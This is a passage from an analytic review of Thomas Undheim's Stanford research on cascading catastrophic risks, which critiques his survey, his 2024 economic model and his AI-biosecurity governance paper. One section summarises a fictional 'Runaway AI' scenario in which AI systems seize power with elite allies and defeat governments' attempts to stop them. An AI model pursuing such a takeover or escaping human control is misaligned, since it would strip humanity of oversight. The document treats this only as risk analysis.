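His main subject was cascading risks, his term for connected risks that amplify each other and cause accumulating damage. For example, a drought could lead to a war, which then leaves governments unable to control an epidemic. In a CISAC talk that April, *How Cascading Risks from Technology, Geopolitics, and Ecology Accumulate* (Undheim, 2023), he argued that even mid-range risks could contribute to a catastrophe, depending on the size of their interactions and the order in which they happen, a possibility that someone studying one risk at a time would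 miss.

The talk's announcement describes a programme of video scenarios, surveys, technology reviews and case studies of Nigeria, Mexico, India, Scandinavia and the United States. Undheim also taught a course called The Future of Global Systemic Risk. The best-documented results are a survey and two journal articles. Grants from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of work on catastrophic risks, supported both articles.

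### The Cascading Risk Study

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Stanford Cascading Risk Study* lists Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine, as principal investigator and Undheim as the day-to-day contact. The study began with five scenarios for 2075, each a short story about how civilisation might collapse. Respondents could watch or read the scenarios, then fill in a 20-minute online survey about risk.

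In *Scenarios 2075*, Undheim (2023) reports the first results, from 145 people. They did not consider 2075 a relevant date for human extinction but were strongly concerned about 2225 and beyond. They worried most about technology, particularly biotechnology, AI and the combination of the two.

Undheim calls the respondents an "expert sample", a generous description because the study's website invited futurists, scientists, activists, students and executives, along with anyone likely to be affected by future risks or innovations. He also advertised the survey on his own podcast, Futurized, in *Stanford Cascading Risk Study*. People who volunteer for a survey about human extinction probably worry about it more than most, which makes the respondents' lack of concern about 2075 more striking. Their lack of concern also contrasts with the scenarios, which SERI published as *Extinction Scenarios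 for 2075*.

According to Undheim, the survey confirmed that his five forces of disruption were relevant. This is weak support, because he had built the scenarios around those forces and the survey included summaries of them.

The study also used a custom board game. Focus group volunteers would play it in a session of about three hours, either at Stanford, near Boston, or in a simulated version online. The name *End of The World 2075* comes from the title of an interview on the Redefining Society and Technology Podcast, *Shall we play a game*. It may be the game's real name or the host's joke, since Undheim's talk and the study's website mention the game without naming it. Neither gives its rules or any findings from it.

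In the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's undated call for participants, *Cascading Polycrisis Showdown 2040*, Undheim sought 25 people for a more ambitious exercise, which may never have taken place. They would spend seven hours in the university's emergency operations centre, with each hour representing a day, and face runaway AI, a severe pandemic, climate collapse, a world war and a stock market crash within days of each other. The organisers planned to collect everyone's mobile phones and hand out field rations.

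CREF Atlas, a project dated 2026, is known only from a profile of Undheim. It is unconfirmed what the project is or whether it continues the Stanford work.

### The conference proceedings

SERI held its third annual conference in April 2023 and published the papers that September. *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades* (Zimmer, Undheim and Edwards, 2023) collected work on nuclear war, ecological collapse, biosecurity and AI by researchers in fields ranging from history to public policy. Undheim wrote the introduction with Dan Zimmer. According to Futurized's *Dan Zimmer*, Zimmer's doctorate traced how political arguments about nuclear fallout in the 1950s later shaped arguments about global warming and nuclear winter.

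Several papers examine how risks combine. According to *A review of global existential risks*, a summary by the French foresight journal Futuribles, Florian Ulrich Jehn considers how damage to the biosphere would affect people's chances of surviving a nuclear winter. Daniel Bressler and Jeff Alstott propose an intergovernmental panel on global catastrophic risks.

Undheim also wrote the conclusion, *The Emergence of a Cascading X-Risks Paradigm Steeped in Transdisciplinarity* (2023). He argues that researchers can now begin to describe a common approach to cascading risks, though he admits that how to reduce them "is not yet clear". He says that several "merely" catastrophic risks could together endanger the foundations of human society. In their summary of the volume, the editors go further and say that these risks could endanger human survival. The gap between these two outcomes is the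 main problem with the model he published the following year.

### How the 2024 model works

In March 2024, Undheim and Taimur Ahmad, also at SERI, asked in *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio* how many serious hazards would have to coincide to put the world on a path towards extinction. Ahmad handled the data and the methodology. The two translated each of the survey's five scenarios into changes in growth rates.

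| Scenario | Main events | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and Collapse | Fusion power brings a boom, then a severe depression from 2050 | High rise 2030–2050, high fall 2050–2075 |
| Climate Cataclysm | Warming reaches up to 4°C; drought destroys half of food production in 2055 | Medium fall 2040–2075, high fall in 2055 |
| Runaway AI | Elites ally with AI systems that nobody can stop | High rise 2050–2075, high fall in social indicators |
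| Synthetic Biology Unleashed in the Wild | Two laboratory leaks contaminate ecosystems and water | Medium rise in technology, high fall in most non-economic indicators |
| World War III | Nuclear war begins in 2055; famine follows | High fall 2055–2075 |

The next step was to choose 19 indicators with published historical data. Five cover science and technology, four governance, four business and the economy, three social dynamics, and three environment and health. These categories closely match the forces of disruption in *Future Tech*. The indicators include world GDP, trade as a share of GDP, patent applications, armed conflicts, migration, carbon dioxide concentration and adult obesity. Some are loose proxies. Obesity, for example, is the only health indicator, although two of the five stories involve disease on a vast scale.

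For each indicator, Undheim and Ahmad calculated a compound annual growth rate, the steady yearly rate that would produce the change over the whole period. World GDP grew by 3.5% a year in their data. They projected these trends to 2075 and then altered them for each scenario. A "high" change alters the growth rate by 50% and a "medium" change by 30%, so a high negative shock would normally cut GDP growth from 3.5% to 1.75%. They based the timing on the Great Depression, assuming that the effects of a shock last about a decade and are worst in the first five to seven years.

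They then combined scenarios in three ways: runaway AI with synthetic biology, climate cataclysm with runaway AI, and economic collapse with climate cataclysm and a crisis of governance. A fourth combination, the "monster" scenario, contains every disaster from the five stories.

Undheim and Ahmad converted the indicators to a common scale from 0 to 1 and combined them into an index for each area of society, giving more weight to those they thought important. They made these indices decline rather than grow more slowly, with "minimal rebound" before 2075. For the monster scenario, they also multiplied the downward effect by 1.1 to 1.3.

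### Recovery from one disaster or several

In the model, the world economy recovers within 25 years when catastrophes occur one at a time, but has not recovered by 2075 when several occur close together around 2050. Undheim and Ahmad conclude that humanity must avoid significant cascades "at all costs".

The first finding is less reassuring than it sounds. In two of the five single scenarios, runaway AI and synthetic biology, GDP never falls below its normal path, so there is no economic loss to recover from. In World War III, GDP is 80% below its 2025 level in 2070 but back to about the 2025 level by 2075. Taken literally, this would require growth of about 38% a year for five years, which no large economy has sustained, just after a nuclear winter and while governments are collapsing.

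The second finding follows largely from the assumptions. Much depends on the switch to negative growth, as a calculation not in the paper shows. If 3.5% growth halves to 1.75%, output after 25 years is 1.54 times its starting level. If growth is −1.75% instead, output falls to 0.64 of that level. The modellers chose which path to apply. They mostly slowed growth for single disasters, although it turns negative in World War III, and they made negative growth the rule for combined disasters. They also limited the rebound in advance. They come close to acknowledging this in their discussion, where they contrast the sharp recovery during the Great Depression with their model, which "does not allow for that".

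It is reasonable for a model to assume that combined disasters do much more damage than separate ones, since a country at war has less money and attention for a drought. But the size of the extra damage is in dispute, and the paper does not measure it. The model also assumes that there would be no rebound, so it cannot provide evidence for that claim.

The step from economic decline to extinction is weaker still. Undheim and Ahmad write in the abstract that a modest interaction between three to five catastrophes results in a path to extinction "based on economic decline alone". If the world economy grew by 3.5% a year until 2050 and then shrank by 1.75% a year until 2075, it would end up about 50% larger than in 2025, when it supported some eight billion people. Multiplying the rate of decline by 1.3 would still leave it about a third larger. The model's decline may be steeper, because Undheim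 and Ahmad don't state the negative rates they used, but people can survive a very large fall in output.

Mortality can even fall during an economic slump. For their assumptions about the Depression, Undheim and Ahmad cite *Life and Death During the Great Depression* (2009), in which Granados and Roux found that American life expectancy rose during the worst years. A nuclear war or a global famine, by contrast, would kill people through radiation, cold and hunger, which the model leaves out, so the model cannot rule out extinction either.

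A weaker version of the claim might hold. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that existential risk includes collapse from which humanity never recovers, even if some people live on. A depression that shows no sign of ending could be an early stage of such a collapse. But the projection stops in 2075, and 25 years is far too short to show that the depression is permanent.

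The paper is also inconsistent about how many disasters it takes. The figure is three to five in the abstract. In the discussion it is five to seven if each disaster only adds its own damage, and fewer if they magnify one another. In the conclusion it is "two or more". Different assumptions about how disasters interact could explain some of this variation, but then the number depends mostly on the assumption. It is also unclear how five scenarios could produce a threshold of seven, unless the count includes separate events within a scenario, such as the two laboratory leaks.

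Undheim and Ahmad acknowledge other limits. They modelled the effect of every force only on economic growth and decline, and they did not follow any chain of events from one disaster to the next. They kept some growth rates that they considered unrealistic, including those for connected devices and the falling cost of sequencing genomes. They concede that even the monster scenario does not immediately lead to extinction, and that their results are no reason to ignore single risks. They recommend further work with many more indicators and with estimates of deaths.

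They also expect a fuller simulation to give far worse results, because it would include more interactions. That is a guess, since it would also include more ways to adapt, such as changing crops or moving production. Their practical advice doesn't depend on this guess. They favour a portfolio of measures, especially those that reduce several risks at once, which seems sensible whether the threshold is two disasters or seven. The phrase "at all costs" is harder to defend, because the model includes neither the cost of prevention nor the probability of any disaster.

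### The Runaway AI scenario

In this story, the AI systems of the first few decades after 2025 lack general intelligence, the ability to handle most kinds of intellectual task. Things change abruptly around 2050, by which time the world's top 100 supercomputers have quantum processors. The machines seize power with the help of wealthy groups that paid for their development, share their aims and bring them into important institutions. Governments try to stop this and fail, and by 2070 a governing class of human–machine hybrids has an IQ above 250.

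The political part of the story doesn't depend on this timetable, because a small group could use a powerful AI system to escape ordinary checks on its power whether the system arrived in 2030 or 2050.

The scenario shows the problem with using GDP to measure catastrophe, because economic output rises even as most of humanity loses control of its future. Undheim and Ahmad lower the social indicators, but a reader who looked only at output would take this for one of the best futures in the paper.

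In a 2023 interview with the Redefining Society and Technology Podcast, Undheim said he had not signed that year's open letter calling for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems because he didn't see how anyone could be certain that this was the moment to stop. He said AI "doesn't quite rise to the existential level for me" and that he didn't expect a computer to take over the world.

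He still thought it very necessary to control the technology. He worried that companies and governments would build AI into so many processes that they could no longer turn it off without shutting down society. He also feared that each new crisis would distract governments from the others, so that they prepared for the last pandemic while neglecting the climate and AI. This argument for studying risks together is more persuasive than the 2024 model, and it doesn't depend on a claim about extinction.

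### Governing AI-enabled synthetic biology

Synthetic biology is the design or redesign of living things for useful purposes, such as making medicines or food. In February 2024, a few weeks before the model, Undheim published *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology*, a review of how governments and others might oversee the field as researchers use AI more. The evidence on his main subject was thin because only five of the review's 204 sources were research papers that discussed what generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, would mean for synthetic biology.

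The title refers to the arcade game in which a player hits moles with a mallet as they pop up. In Undheim's version, many players have small mallets, such as laws, professional norms and votes, and must strike at every level of society at once to keep a risk down. He lists six levels: global, national, corporate, laboratories and start-ups, scientists and their networks, and citizens. He wants a mix of four approaches at each level.

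- Precaution relies on binding rules. Examples are the certification of high-security laboratories and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.
- Stewardship uses softer tools, including technical standards, professional certificates and shared good practice.
- Bottom-up governance depends on trust, prizes and regular review by the people doing the work.
- Laissez-faire leaves most decisions to companies, competition and individual judgement.

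Undheim finds that the literature most supports active stewardship, but he thinks top-down orders are not enough. This preference fits his career, since stewardship includes standards at the global, national and corporate levels. The emphasis on safety culture also fits his career. He suggests that motivating scientists to manage risks well may matter more than improving their skills.

His most concrete proposal is to review the rules on dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research that somebody could misuse to cause serious harm. He says these rules badly need updating for AI and that the review "should begin immediately". He also points out that neither the main American manual on laboratory safety nor its World Health Organization counterpart mentions precautions for AI. One danger he sees is that AI will tempt ordinary laboratories to attempt work that belongs in more secure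 ones, particularly in countries with weak oversight. Limits on access to some AI design tools might also be necessary.

These proposals are more useful than the framework around them. Six levels and four approaches make 24 combinations, and Undheim wants all of them active at once, without saying which should come first when money or staff run short. Some of them also conflict. The corporate lobbying and push for deregulation he lists under laissez-faire could easily weaken the binding rules he lists under precaution. He recognises that soft rules can delay hard ones, but monitoring the problem and innovating responsibly, as he suggests, doesn't settle who should give way.

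In the paper's abstract, Undheim writes that AI "significantly increases biorisks". He is more cautious in the conclusion, where he writes that it will probably take a few years for the threat to become clear, because suitable biological data sets still have to mature. He adds that AI could also reduce risk, for example by helping to detect pathogens.

The US National Academies gave a narrower assessment in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), concluding that the AI tools of the time could not design a new virus from scratch and that turning a computer design into a working organism still took laboratory skill and equipment. They advised the government to keep assessing the tools and to watch for new data sets that might make them more capable. These findings support Undheim's cautious conclusion more than they support his abstract. They also suggest that regulators could track particular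 capabilities and tighten the rules as those capabilities appear, a sequence his framework lacks. However, the assessment describes the tools of early 2025, and regulators would have to repeat it often for this approach to work.
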